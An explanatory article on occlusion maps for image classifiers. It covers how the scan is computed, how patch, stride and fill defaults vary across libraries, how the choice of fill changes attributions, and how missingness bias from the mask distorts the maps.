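# The Limitations of Occlusion Maps for Image Models

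## How an occlusion map is made

An occlusion map is a heatmap of how much an image model's output changes when someone covers each part of a picture in turn. If the output falls a long way when a grey square covers a dog's face, the face stands out on the map, and the natural reading is that the model relied on it. Occlusion is one of many attribution methods, which score each part of an input by its contribution to the output. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) introduced the technique for image classifiers, and researchers still use it, particularly in medical imaging. Most of its well-known limitations come from a particular step of the procedure.

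### What the model takes in and gives out

An image classifier takes in a grid of numbers and gives out one number per class. Zeiler and Fergus's model took colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, with three values per pixel, so about 150,000 numbers went in. Out came 1,000 probabilities, one for each category in ImageNet, the photograph collection that supplied the 1.3 million training images. Just before the end the model has a raw number for each class, the logit, and a last step called softmax turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

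$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

A forward pass is one run of the model from input to output. An occlusion map tracks a single output number, called the "score" here. The user chooses whether the score is the probability of one class or its logit.

Their model was a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters across the image, then more filters across the results, layer after layer. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers respond to things like dog faces and keyboards. A vision transformer, the main alternative today, cuts the image into small square tiles, turns each tile into a list of numbers, and passes information between the tiles through a mechanism called attention. The occlusion procedure is the same for both kinds of model.

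*Salience Maps* (Bau, 2024), a course chapter on methods of this kind, gives two reasons why people can't read an explanation directly from the network. The computation is long and hard to follow, and a single pixel means very little on its own. Covering parts of the image avoids both problems because it doesn't require following the computation and uses regions large enough for a person to recognise.

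### The scan

The user first runs the model on the unaltered image to get a baseline score. They then cover a small square of the image with a grey patch, run the model again and record the new score. They move the patch by a fixed number of pixels (the stride), restore the pixels it no longer covers, and score the image again, repeating this until the patch has crossed the whole image. To make the map, they colour each patch position according to its score.

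As a formula, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give in slightly different notation, the value for patch $p$ is

$$\phi_p = f(x) - f(x_{p \to \text{fill}})$$

where $x$ is the image, $f$ is the score, and $x_{p \to \text{fill}}$ is the same image with the fill (grey, say) in place of the patch. With invented numbers: suppose the model gives "Pomeranian" a probability of 0.90 on the original photograph. With the face covered the probability is 0.20, so the face gets 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. Covering a corner of the carpet leaves 0.88, a value of 0.02. Covering some distracting object might push the probability up to 0.95, and that patch then gets −0.05. Negative values are perfectly legitimate and mark regions that were holding the score down.

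Zeiler and Fergus plotted only the second term, the probability with the square in place, so low values mark the important regions in their pictures. Since $f(x)$ is constant for any one image, both kinds of plot carry the same information.

An occlusion value measures how much the score changes when one patch is removed and everything else stays, so the values don't necessarily add up to the total score. Sarpong and Commey use a toy model with two inputs, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, at the point (1, 1), where the score is 1. Setting either input to zero takes the score to 0, so each input gets an occlusion value of 1, and the values sum to 2. If the model computes the larger of the two inputs instead, zeroing either one changes nothing, and both get a value of 0 even though the score depends entirely on the pair.

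### The Pomeranian, the wheel and the hound

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether a classifier that correctly labels a photograph "car wheel" is using the wheel or the road and bodywork that tend to surround wheels. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs does not show which. They moved a grey square across three test images. At each position they recorded the probability of the correct class, the most probable label, and the activity of the fifth-layer feature map (the grid of responses from a single filter) that had responded most strongly to the uncovered image.

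The first photograph showed a Pomeranian with a tennis ball. The probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. The top label stayed the same for most positions of the square, but it changed to "tennis ball" when the square covered the face and left the ball in view. In the second photograph, the strongest fifth-layer feature responded to lettering on the car, but the score for "car wheel" fell most when the square covered the wheel. The third photograph contained several objects besides an Afghan hound. Its strongest feature responded to faces, while the class probability depended on the dog. Zeiler and Fergus attributed this difference to the classifier's use of many feature maps at once.

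They concluded that the model does localise objects. That seems right for these three pictures, and Bau calls the result very surprising for its time, because it had been far from clear that a "dog" classifier would depend on any small portion of an image. But these are only three pictures, and the account of the experiment gives neither the size of the square nor the stride. The Pomeranian result also supports a narrower claim, that the model depends heavily on the dog's face. MathWorks' *occlusionSensitivity*, the documentation for MATLAB's version of the scan, gives a similar, more recent example in which the label "golden retriever" depends heavily on one eye and one ear.

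The car wheel is perhaps the most instructive of the three examples. The scan, which tested the output directly, indicated that the wheel drove the decision, whereas the strongest internal feature alone would have suggested the lettering.

### What the user has to choose

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found that 26 explanation methods work by removing parts of the input, and that three choices specify any of them: how to remove a part, which behaviour of the model to watch, and how to summarise the effects. For occlusion these are replacement with a fixed value, the prediction, and removal of one part at a time. In practice the user has to settle rather more than that:

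- the size of the patch
- its shape
- the stride
- the fill
- whether the score is a probability or a logit
- how to combine the values where patches overlap

Patch size, stride and fill value vary across software. Captum, a library of attribution methods for PyTorch, requires the user to choose the patch size and defaults to a stride of 1 and a fill of 0. PyTorch's tutorial *Model Interpretability using Captum* uses a 45-pixel square. XAITK's *SlidingWindow* and MONAI, a medical-imaging library, have their own defaults. Two recent papers use other combinations. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) uses occlusion maps to compare networks of different depths, and *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a study that showed the maps to people solving visual puzzles with a model's help.

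| Source | Patch (pixels) | Stride (pixels) | Fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | user must choose | 1 | 0 |
| PyTorch tutorial | 45 × 45 | 9 | 0, which is grey after normalisation |
| MathWorks | 20% of input size | 10% of input size | mean of each colour channel |
| XAITK | 50 × 50 | 20 | not part of this function |
| MONAI (version 0.9.0) | 15 × 15 | 1 | mean of the image |
| *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* | 5 × 5 | 1 | added noise, then clipping |
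| *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* | 20 × 20 | 10 | 0 |

On a 224-pixel image, the MathWorks default is a 45-pixel square, with nine times the area of MONAI's. A fill value of 0 means mid-grey if the average colour of the training images has first been subtracted, as many pipelines do, and black if the pixel values are raw. The noise method in the sixth row in effect also covers parts of the image, because it clips the normalised values to the range from 0 to 1, which sets every darker-than-average pixel to the mean colour. This clipping has more effect than the noise.

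The choice between probability and logit can change how a map ranks patches. Suppose only two classes matter and the correct one leads by 4 logits, which gives it a probability of 0.98. If hiding a patch lowers its logit by 2, the probability falls to 0.88, a drop of 0.10. If the lead had been only 2 logits, the same change would have lowered the probability from 0.88 to 0.50, a drop of 0.38. Probabilities also depend on the other classes. Hiding the tennis ball could raise the probability of "Pomeranian" without changing the Pomeranian logit, because the probability of "tennis ball" falls and the total must stay at 1. The hidden patch would then get a negative value on a probability map and zero on a logit map.

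When the stride is shorter than the patch, most pixels fall under several patches, so the patches' drops must be combined into one value per pixel. Captum averages them, so a pixel in four patches with drops of 0.70, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.00 gets a value of 0.30. The puzzle study accumulated the values instead. If that means a plain sum, an interior pixel collects four values, because that study's patches overlap by half, while a corner pixel collects one, so the corners come out weaker because of their position alone. According to XAITK, coverage is also uneven whenever the stride does not divide the patch size exactly. With its default patch size of 50 and stride of 20, a pixel away from the borders falls under four to nine patches. At the borders, Captum may cut off the last patch in a row, and the smaller patch hides less of the image.

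Display choices also affect how a map looks. MathWorks offers bicubic interpolation to turn the coarse grid of measurements into a smooth, full-size picture, but the values between grid points are estimated from their neighbors rather than measured. The puzzle study rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1. As a result, a map whose largest drop was 0.007 can look as vivid as one whose largest drop was 0.7. Sarpong and Commey want authors to report the output they tracked, the grouping of pixels, the fill and the display transform, which seems like the minimum needed to compare two maps.

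### Why people still use it

The scan needs only the ability to submit images and read the output, so a hospital could run it on a diagnostic product whose vendor keeps the weights secret. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) notes that perturbation methods in general work across architectures, including black-box vendor models. A gradient map, which is the usual substitute and takes less computation, does need access to the model's internals. It colours each pixel by the derivative of the class score with respect to that pixel, which is how fast the score would change if the pixel's value changed slightly. In the simplest version, described in Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, one forward pass and one gradient computation give a value for every pixel.

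Occlusion is also attractive because each value is measured by experiment, as the difference between two outputs the model produced. Covert and colleagues trace the logic to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in every circumstance but one and attributes any difference in outcome to that circumstance. In occlusion, the circumstance is the replacement of a patch with a fill, which is not quite the same as the absence of the patch.

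An occlusion scan also changes only the model's input. Innani and colleagues distinguish whether a region influences the prediction from whether that influence makes medical sense to a pathologist. A scan could correctly show that a cancer classifier depends on an artefact at the edge of the slide. That would be useful to know about the classifier, but a pathologist would learn nothing about cancer from it.

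At least one other method has outperformed occlusion. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) ran occlusion as one of several comparison methods on 45 microscope slides and scored how well each map ranked the parts of a slide, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Occlusion averaged 0.625, a random map 0.509, and the paper's own method 0.949. The paper's method also beat occlusion on every slide. Gigapixel slides are a hard case for a small moving square, so the gap may well be narrower on ordinary photographs, but occlusion is included in such comparisons more because it is simple than because it performs well.

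### Three limitations

Bau lists three disadvantages. The choice of patch is arbitrary, since the method gives no reason to use a grey square rather than a blur, a circle or an irregular region. The scan is slow because testing every location takes hundreds of runs of the network per image. The result also describes only the image tested and does not generalise to others.

The arbitrary choice of cover, the slowness and the restriction to one image are separate problems, and fixing one leaves the others in place. Changing the fill changes what $\phi_p$ measures. A faster computer would produce exactly the same map sooner. Even a flawless map would describe only one image, and apart from a small test on five dog photographs, Zeiler and Fergus's occlusion results are about individual pictures. The fixes also compete for computing time, because repeating a scan with five different fills takes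 roughly five times as many runs, and repeating it on a thousand images takes a thousand times as many.

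## What to put in place of the hidden pixels

Critics call a grey square an arbitrary choice. They argue that an image classifier has no input value that means "nothing here", so hiding part of an image always means replacing it with something else. Each replacement creates a different comparison, such as the original against a version with a grey patch or against one with a blurred patch. An occlusion map therefore describes the comparison the user set up, and a user who accepted the default fill may not know which one that was. The argument mostly holds for ordinary classifiers, but each step needs some qualification.

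### No pixel value means "nothing here"

An ordinary image classifier can't run unless every input position holds a number. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, point out that vision models cannot handle missing pixels, whereas a user can delete a word from a sentence because text classifiers don't assume an input of fixed length.

Setting hidden pixels to zero still gives them a real colour, black or mid-grey depending on the preprocessing, even though a zero input adds nothing to the weighted sums in the first layer. That colour appears in ordinary photographs as night sky or pavement, and the model cannot distinguish a pixel that someone set to zero from one that was already that colour.

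Covert and colleagues state the problem formally. An explanation needs a function $F(x_S)$ that depends only on the visible part of the image, $x_S$, but the user has $f(x)$, which takes whole images. Many functions $F$ agree with $f$ on every complete image but disagree with one another when part of the image is missing, and $f$ alone gives no grounds for preferring one of them.

A vision transformer partly avoids the problem, because it can run with some of its tiles missing. Most other solutions require a different model. Covert and colleagues describe methods that zero out some inputs during training, so that the model learns to treat zero as "missing", and others that train a separate model for every set of visible inputs. Neither approach helps someone who wants to understand a classifier already in use, because the map would describe the newly trained model instead.

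### What each fill destroys and leaves

Since the user can't take pixels away, they substitute others, as Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues (2024), in *REVEX*, note for images and video alike. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, write the covered image, in slightly different letters, as

$$\tilde{x} = (1-m) \odot x + m \odot r$$

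where $m$ is the mask, equal to 1 inside the patch and 0 outside, $r$ is an image that supplies the fill, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The fills differ in $r(u)$, the value they supply at pixel $u$. The formulas below for constant colour, noise and blur follow Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*.

| Fill | Value at pixel $u$ | What it destroys | What it leaves or adds |
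|---|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | $r(u) = c$ | all content of the patch | a flat area with sharp edges |
| Mean colour | $r(u)$ = average over the patch, the image or the training set | detail and shape | the patch's overall colour, if the average is its own |
| Noise | $r(u) = \eta(u)$, an independent random draw for each pixel | all content of the patch | speckle |
| Blur | $r(u) = \sum_v g_\sigma(v-u)\,x(v)$, a weighted average of nearby pixels | fine detail | colour and coarse shape |
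| Shuffled pixels | $r(u) = x(\pi(u))$, where $\pi$ reorders the patch's pixels at random | the arrangement | exactly the same colours |
| Patch from another image | $r(u) = x'(u)$ | the original content | real content that may not fit |
| Generated content | $r \sim p_G(x_p \mid x_{\setminus p})$, a generator's guess from the surroundings | what the surroundings don't reveal | what they do reveal |

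Blurring is the gentlest way to remove content, but it leaves large shapes visible. Fong and Vedaldi used a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 10 pixels. On a black background, this blur reduces the brightness at the centre of a long white line 2 pixels wide from 1 to about 0.08, but the centre of a white bar 60 pixels wide stays above 0.99. Fur and lettering disappear, but a mountain does not, as Covert and colleagues point out. Agarwal and Nguyen applied equally heavy blur to the whole of 2,000 photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly. The average probability of the right class was still 0.32, compared with 0.001 for guessing among 1,000 classes.

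A fill fully removes a patch if any two images that differ only inside that patch become identical once it is filled. A constant fill does this. The images may still differ after a blur, a shuffle or a fill with the patch's mean colour, because these fills depend on the hidden pixels. Covert and colleagues exclude blurring from their strict definition of removal for this reason. The leftover information can still be useful. If shuffling the pixels in a patch of tiger fur barely changes the score, the model was probably using the orange and black there rather than the stripes.

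Agarwal and Nguyen also compared four fills. They took 1,000 photographs of birds, outlined each bird with a segmentation model, and filled the outline. The classifier Inception-v3 had labelled 92.3% of the original photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 26.4% with the bird blurred, 13.3% with grey, 8.9% with content from an inpainter (a model that fills gaps in images), and 4.4% with noise.

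They took low accuracy as a sign that the fill had removed the bird. By that standard noise did best, even though the bird's shape was still visible in the noise-filled pictures. Accuracy can also fall because the fill disrupts how the classifier processes the whole picture. Researchers call it missingness bias when a model responds to the fill as if it were image content, and they can't tell from accuracy alone whether a drop comes from this bias or from successful removal.

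### One model and one image under three fills

A model small enough to check by hand shows how much the fill can matter. Suppose an image consists of two patches with brightnesses $a$ and $b$, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the score is $f = 2a + b$. In this image $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.9$, so the score is 1.1. Covering one patch at a time with brightness $r$ gives

$$\phi_a = 2(a - r), \qquad \phi_b = b - r$$

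| Fill | $\phi_a$ | $\phi_b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Black, $r = 0$ | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Mid-grey, $r = 0.5$ | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| White, $r = 1$ | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The model and the image are the same for all three fills. With black, both patches support the score and $b$ has the larger effect. With mid-grey, $a$ counts against the score and has twice the effect of $b$. With white, both patches count against the score.

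Only the order by size changes here, because $b$ has the higher signed value in all three rows. This depends on the values chosen. If $a$ were 0.6, black would give 1.2 and 0.9 while mid-grey would give 0.2 and 0.4, so the signed order would change too.

Each row of the table is correct for its own comparison. Sarpong and Commey describe the reference in any attribution method as the answer to "Compared to what?" Patch $a$ is dark and brightness raises the score, so the patch raises the score a little compared with black and lowers it a lot compared with white.

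A rule such as "always set the patch to zero" doesn't determine the replacement brightness, because that depends on the preprocessing. If the preprocessing subtracts 0.5 from every brightness, the same model becomes $f = 2a' + b' + 1.5$, with $a' = -0.4$ and $b' = 0.4$. Each image still gets the same output as before, but zero is now mid-grey, so the map changes from the first row of the table to the second.

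The difficulty also extends beyond occlusion. Integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one, gives $2(a-r)$ and $b-r$ for this model too. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) discuss the assumptions implicit in different choices of reference, which they call the baseline, for image classifiers. They connect the choice to the general question of what it means for a feature to be missing.

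To say how much a patch contributed in a particular image, the user has to compare it with something. The gradient alone, which is 2 for $a$ and 1 for $b$ whatever the fill, can't show this. Fong and Vedaldi explain that the gradient of a linear model is the same for every image, so it describes the model and contains nothing specific to this one.

### When the patch already matches the fill

If a patch already has the colour of the fill, covering it leaves the image unchanged, so the patch's value is $f(x) - f(x) = 0$ however heavily the model depends on it. With a black fill, the occlusion map for a classifier that recognises panthers by their black coats would show values near zero across most of the coat. These values correctly measure how much the score would change if the area were black, but they don't mean that the model ignores the area.

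Filling each patch with its own mean colour makes such matches common. In the linear example it gives zero for both patches, although the score depends only on them. Sokol and Flach describe the same problem in LIME, a popular method that covers random sets of superpixels (groups of adjacent, similar pixels) and fits a simple model to the resulting scores. They say LIME fills each superpixel with its own mean colour, which is often close to the original. Out-of-focus backgrounds are especially hard to hide this way. Finer segmentation tends to make the problem worse, because smaller regions are more uniform, and colour differences between neighbouring superpixels can preserve an object's outline.

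In one example, a classifier labelled a photograph "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%. Covering every superpixel but one lowered the probability to 77% when the fill was mean colours and to 9% when it was black. The choice of fill can therefore make a large difference, but one picture doesn't show how large the difference typically is.

Sokol and Flach point out that any single masking colour, including black, works as intended only if none of the model's classes is particularly associated with that colour.

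### Averaging over what could have been there

Instead of choosing one fill, the user could try many possible contents and average the results. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, developed this idea for image networks under the name prediction difference analysis, extending a 2008 method by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko. They define the probability of class $c$ without patch $p$ as an average over everything the patch could contain, weighted by how likely each content is given the rest of the image:

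$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus p}) = \sum_{x_p} p(x_p \mid x_{\setminus p})\; p(c \mid x_{\setminus p}, x_p)$$

Here $x_{\setminus p}$ is the image without the patch and $x_p$ is one possible content. They then compare the two probabilities through their odds, where $\text{odds}(q) = q/(1-q)$, and call the result the weight of evidence:

$$\text{WE}_p = \log_2 \text{odds}\big(p(c \mid x)\big) - \log_2 \text{odds}\big(p(c \mid x_{\setminus p})\big)$$

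Suppose "Pomeranian" has a probability of 0.90 on the full image, and an average probability of 0.20 when the face region is filled with each of ten sampled contents. The odds are 9 and 0.25, a ratio of 36, so the face has a weight of evidence of about 5.2 bits.

The argument for this method comes from probability theory. If the classifier outputs the probability of a class given the whole image, then the probability given only the visible part must be this weighted average. Covert and colleagues argue that no other way of removing features is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. Filling a patch with grey instead gives the model's probability for an image that contains a grey square.

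Filling a hidden region with its average colour can replace averaging the model's output over the region's possible contents only if the model is linear. Suppose a region is black in half of all images and white in the other half, and a fog detector outputs 0.1 for either colour but 0.9 for mid-grey. The detector's average output over the real possibilities is 0.1, but filling the region with the mean colour, mid-grey, gives 0.9.

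Nobody knows the true distribution of image patches, so Zintgraf and colleagues tried two approximations. Marginal sampling ignores the rest of the picture and pastes in patches from the same position in other images. Conditional sampling draws the contents from a multivariate normal distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions, based on a narrow border around the patch. For a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, it uses the surrounding 14 by 14 window. They used ten samples per patch because they saw no significant difference with more. The analysis took an average of 20 to 70 minutes per image, depending on the network.

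In their examples, an ostrich and a saxophone, conditional sampling produced maps that concentrated more closely on the object. This is encouraging, but the comparison uses only a few pictures, and a map concentrated on the object looks better even if the model also uses the background.

Conditional sampling also changes what a high value means. As Zintgraf and colleagues say, a pixel must then be both relevant to the class and hard to predict from its neighbours. Suppose a model's score is $f = a$, where $a$ is the brightness of one pixel, and a neighbouring pixel's brightness $b$ always equals $a$. When the first pixel is hidden, $b$ reveals its brightness, so conditional sampling always fills in the original and the pixel's value in the map is zero, even though the model uses only that pixel. Marginal sampling would give it a value of $a$ minus its average brightness, which is usually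 not zero.

According to Sarpong and Commey, the marginal and conditional versions agree only when the features are independent, which neighbouring pixels rarely are. Conditional sampling measures what a patch adds to the information in the rest of the picture. Marginal sampling comes closer to measuring how the model uses the patch, but it creates odd images, such as a dog with a piece of sea in place of its face. Neither method can be relied on to measure both.

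### Filling the gap with a generator

A normal distribution over small windows can fill in sky but not an eye. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, replaced it with a generative network trained to complete photographs. Instead of sliding a patch, their method, FIDO, starts by giving every pixel a 50% probability of being dropped and samples masks from these probabilities. The generator fills the dropped pixels, the classifier scores the result, and an optimiser adjusts the probabilities. In the version they preferred, the optimiser searches for a small set of original pixels that keeps the class score high, and the final probabilities form the map. The optimiser needs the classifier's gradients, so FIDO, unlike occlusion, can't be used on a closed product.

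Agarwal and Nguyen kept the sliding patch but filled it using an inpainter called DeepFill instead of grey. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, placing a 53-pixel square outside the labelled box around the object changed the score by an average of 0.09 with grey and 0.04 with inpainting. In a photograph of a nail, the grey square lowered the score even when it was far from the nail.

They attribute the extra drop to the grey samples looking unrealistic. That is plausible, but some of the drop could be real, since classifiers do use backgrounds. An inpainter that replaces one stretch of workbench with another would hide that part of the drop.

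Filling the sliding patch with inpainting instead of grey made the maps modestly more accurate. Agarwal and Nguyen used each map to draw a box around the object and counted an error when the box overlapped too little with the labelled one. The error rate was 41.9% with grey and 38.95% with inpainting. A box around the entire image, which needs no map, has an error rate of 39.7% in their table but 38.56% in the caption above it, so inpainting did either slightly better or slightly worse than that box.

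Chang and colleagues also had mixed results. One of their tests crops the image to the region the map highlights, enlarges the crop, and gives lower (better) scores to small regions that the classifier still recognises. Their strongest generator scored −0.021 on this test, the best of six fills, against 0.836 for the mean colour. On the box-drawing test it was the worst of the six, with 57.0% errors against 53.1% for the mean colour and 46.7% for a simple average of nearby pixels. They argue that human-drawn boxes are a poor standard because a classifier may need only a small part of an object. That seems right, but the evidence for the generator then comes mainly from tests that favour compact maps.

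### When the generator paints the object back

An inpainter continues what is visible around the gap, so if the patch covers part of a freight car, DeepFill completes the freight car. In Agarwal and Nguyen's example, a grey patch over part of the car cut the probability of "freight car" from 0.832 to 0.391. They note that inpainted samples often produce smaller drops because they look more realistic. But a user learns little from the smaller drop about whether the model depends on that part of the car, because the inpainter has replaced it with something very similar.

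Generated fills have a similar problem to flat fills. A flat fill gives a map value of zero where the image already has that colour, and a generated fill gives values near zero wherever the generator can predict the hidden content.

Two tests of fill quality use opposite standards. Chang and colleagues hid random pixels in 1,000 images and preferred fills that kept the probability of the right class high, whereas Agarwal and Nguyen hid whole birds and preferred fills that lowered accuracy. Each standard suits its own mask, because random gaps leave most of an object's shape visible, while a bird-shaped gap removes the bird. The patch in an ordinary scan often covers part of an object, so it isn't obvious whether a good fill should restore the object or erase it.

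Generators also introduce errors. Agarwal and Nguyen tried the inpainter DeepFill on 50 bird photographs. It produced realistic backgrounds when they removed the bird, but when they kept the bird and removed everything else, it put feathers and beaks in the background, because its training had not prepared it for that task. The preferred version of FIDO requires the same network to perform that task. Chang and colleagues accept that their results can be no better than the generator.

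*Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (2021) raises a different objection, that existing generative fills constrain the explanation too strongly. It proposes filling the hidden pixels with knockoffs, synthetic variables that preserve the correlations of the originals but add no information about the class.

The main results of both infilling papers depend on one inpainter from 2018. Diffusion models, which build up a picture by removing noise in steps, can now produce much more convincing content. Chang and colleagues expected better generators to improve the best results their method could achieve, and for stray feathers that is probably true. Better generators may not reduce painting back, however, because they are also better at inferring what the patch was hiding. Averaging over many completions would help where the surroundings leave doubt about the hidden content, since some completions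 would omit the object, but each extra completion requires another run of the generator and the classifier.

### The fill is separate from the rest of the method

The three choices in Covert and colleagues' framework are independent, so a user can combine any way of removing a part with any output and any summary. In *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), a shorter account of the framework, occlusion and prediction difference analysis differ only in how they remove features. FIDO and extremal perturbations, a method that searches for a mask and blurs what it hides, likewise differ only in what they put in place of the hidden pixels. In the longer paper, Covert and colleagues mixed the options to build and compare more than 60 new methods.

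The scan and the subtraction in $\phi_p$ work equally well with any fill $r$, so the choice of grey is arbitrary as far as the occlusion method is concerned. When two published methods disagree about an image, the fill alone may be responsible, which is easy to check by swapping it.

### Choosing a fill to fit a question

The choice of fill can depend on what the user wants to know. Fong and Vedaldi argue that the meaning of an explanation depends on the meaning of the change to the input, and some changes have a clear meaning. An engineer worried about mud on a camera lens has good reason to use an opaque brown patch. Someone testing whether blurring faces stops a model from identifying people should use blur, and the coarse shape it leaves behind is part of the test. For a radiologist asking what made a scan look abnormal, the natural comparison is healthy tissue in the same place.

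The linear example is much less troubling when its variables stand for something real. If $a$ and $b$ are the brightnesses of two lamps, black means "off", and the lamps contribute 0.2 and 0.9 by being on. The mid-grey and white rows are still correct, but they describe dimming or brightening the lamps to some other level, which the user may have no reason to care about.

This answers the objection only for people who have a comparison in mind. Many users just want to know which parts of the picture the model relied on. That question doesn't determine which fill to use, so in practice they get their software's default. They could repeat the scan with several fills and keep only the findings that hold under all of them. In the linear example, neither patch's effect has the same sign under black, grey and white fills, so without a reason to prefer one fill, the user shouldn't claim that either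 patch supports the score.

Even if the question is sensible, the scan may not test it. A brown square is a fair substitute for mud only if the model responds to it as it would to mud, and a classifier trained on clean photographs may respond to the square's straight edges instead.

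## When the model reacts to the mask

Covering a patch can lower the model's score for a class because it hides evidence for that class, or because the cover itself looks like something else, as scattered black squares look like a crossword puzzle. Missingness bias is the part of the change that comes from the cover. An occlusion map shows only the total change, so a bright patch may mark evidence, bias or both.

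### Why the map can't separate them

Suppose $F(x_{\setminus p})$ is the score the model would give if patch $p$ were truly absent. The occlusion value then splits into two parts:

$$\phi_p = \underbrace{f(x) - F(x_{\setminus p})}_{\text{evidence lost}} + \underbrace{F(x_{\setminus p}) - f(x_{p \to \text{fill}})}_{\text{missingness bias}}$$

The user measures $f(x)$ and $f(x_{p \to \text{fill}})$ but not $F$, which cancels out of the sum. A value of 0.30 could therefore be 0.30 of evidence and no bias, or 0.05 of evidence and 0.25 of bias. The bias can also be negative if the cover resembles the class whose score the user is tracking.

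Covert and colleagues pointed out that a classifier's behaviour on whole images doesn't determine what $F$ should be, so the split is partly a matter of convention. Extreme cases are still clear. If a classifier labels a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle once a few parts are masked, it is reacting to the mask on any sensible definition of removal.

Suppose a model has only two classes, "dog" with a logit of 4 and "crossword puzzle" with a logit of 0, so the probability of "dog" is 0.98. Covering the dog's face lowers the dog logit to 1, and the probability falls to 0.73. Covering a patch of carpet leaves the dog logit at 4, but the dark square raises the crossword logit to 3, and the probability again falls to 0.73. An occlusion map that shows the drop in probability gives both patches a value of 0.25.

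A logit map would separate these two patches, with values of 3 and 0, but it would not help if the square's edges lowered the dog logit directly. A simple extra check is to record which class gains when the score falls. In Zeiler and Fergus's photograph of the Pomeranian, the label changed to "tennis ball", which was also in the picture. A change to "crossword puzzle" would have suggested that the model was reacting to the square itself.

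A bias from the mask does little harm if it is the same everywhere. If the mask itself lowers the model's score by 0.05 at every position, every value in the map rises by 0.05 and the patches keep their order. The order can change if the bias varies across the image, which seems likely because a grey square has sharp edges against a blue sky and almost none against wet asphalt.

### Crossword puzzles, mazes and cartons

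In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues measured the effect on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They divided each photograph into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked out more and more of them for a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. For comparison, they left the same squares out of the input to ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, instead of filling them in. They ran the test with squares removed in random order, most salient first, and least salient first.

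The ResNet's predictions on the original photographs were spread fairly evenly over the classes. As squares were blacked out, the predictions became concentrated in a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The labels changed quickly even when the least salient squares were blacked out first, so missing evidence was probably not the main cause. Once a quarter of the image was black, the predictions were largely unrelated to the picture. Jain and colleagues judged this by how close the new label was to the original one in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. For a photograph of a flatworm, the ResNet's labels included "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling", while the transformer kept "flatworm" or switched to "sea slug".

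Filling the squares with the dataset's mean colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel gave very similar results to filling them with black. Blurring reduced the bias but did not remove it. Other convolutional networks had the same problem, and so did the ResNet when the regions were superpixels or squares of other sizes, although the effect was smaller for very large squares.

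The pattern of the squares seems to be part of the cause. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) found that a ResNet-50 lost accuracy faster when squares were masked at random than when the most salient squares were masked first. If the errors came mainly from lost evidence, we would expect the opposite. The paper's explanation is that scattered squares look like a maze or a crossword, while the most salient squares tend to form one connected block.

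### Eight fill colours

Jain and colleagues then tested what this bias does to explanations, using LIME instead of an occlusion scan. The simple model that LIME fits to its randomly covered copies of an image is a linear formula, which predicts the score from which regions are visible:

$$f(x_z) \approx w_0 + \sum_i w_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if region $i$ is visible and 0 if it is covered, $x_z$ is the resulting copy, and the weight $w_i$ is the importance of region $i$. Jain and colleagues used 1,000 copies per image and took the logit of the originally predicted class as the score.

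They repeated this with eight fill colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to zero or full strength. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they compared the top-ranked regions by Jaccard similarity, the number of regions in both sets divided by the number in either. Two sets of 20 regions that share 10 have a similarity of 10/30, or 0.33. Two sets of 20 drawn at random from 196 regions share about two, for a similarity of about 0.05.

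For the ResNet-50, explanations made with different mask colours agreed with each other little more than random explanations did. The model and the photographs were the same in every run, so the explanations depended heavily on the mask colour.

The explanations also failed to predict the ResNet's behaviour. Blacking out the regions that LIME ranked highest changed the label about as quickly as blacking out random ones, and the same was true of masks found by an optimiser.

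### What carries over to one small square

LIME covers far more of an image than an occlusion scan does. If each region has an even chance of being covered, LIME hides about half of each copy, while a 45-pixel square patch hides only 4% of a 224-pixel square image. A single square also doesn't look much like a crossword. The LIME result therefore doesn't show that occlusion maps of a ResNet are nearly random.

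But a small cover usually removes little evidence too, so even a small bias can make up much of a patch's value. The closest measurement of this bias is probably Agarwal and Nguyen's test, in which grey squares placed off the object changed the score by 0.05 more on average than inpainted ones did. That gap is only a rough guide, because some of it may reflect real evidence.

Jain and colleagues also ran a test with larger, more compact covers. They took 21,634 COCO photographs containing people, blacked out the people for the ResNet and removed them for the transformer, and checked whether each model still listed the same other objects. The ResNet's lists changed more. Some of these changes may be legitimate, because a person is evidence for a tennis racket. The two models may also use that evidence to different degrees.

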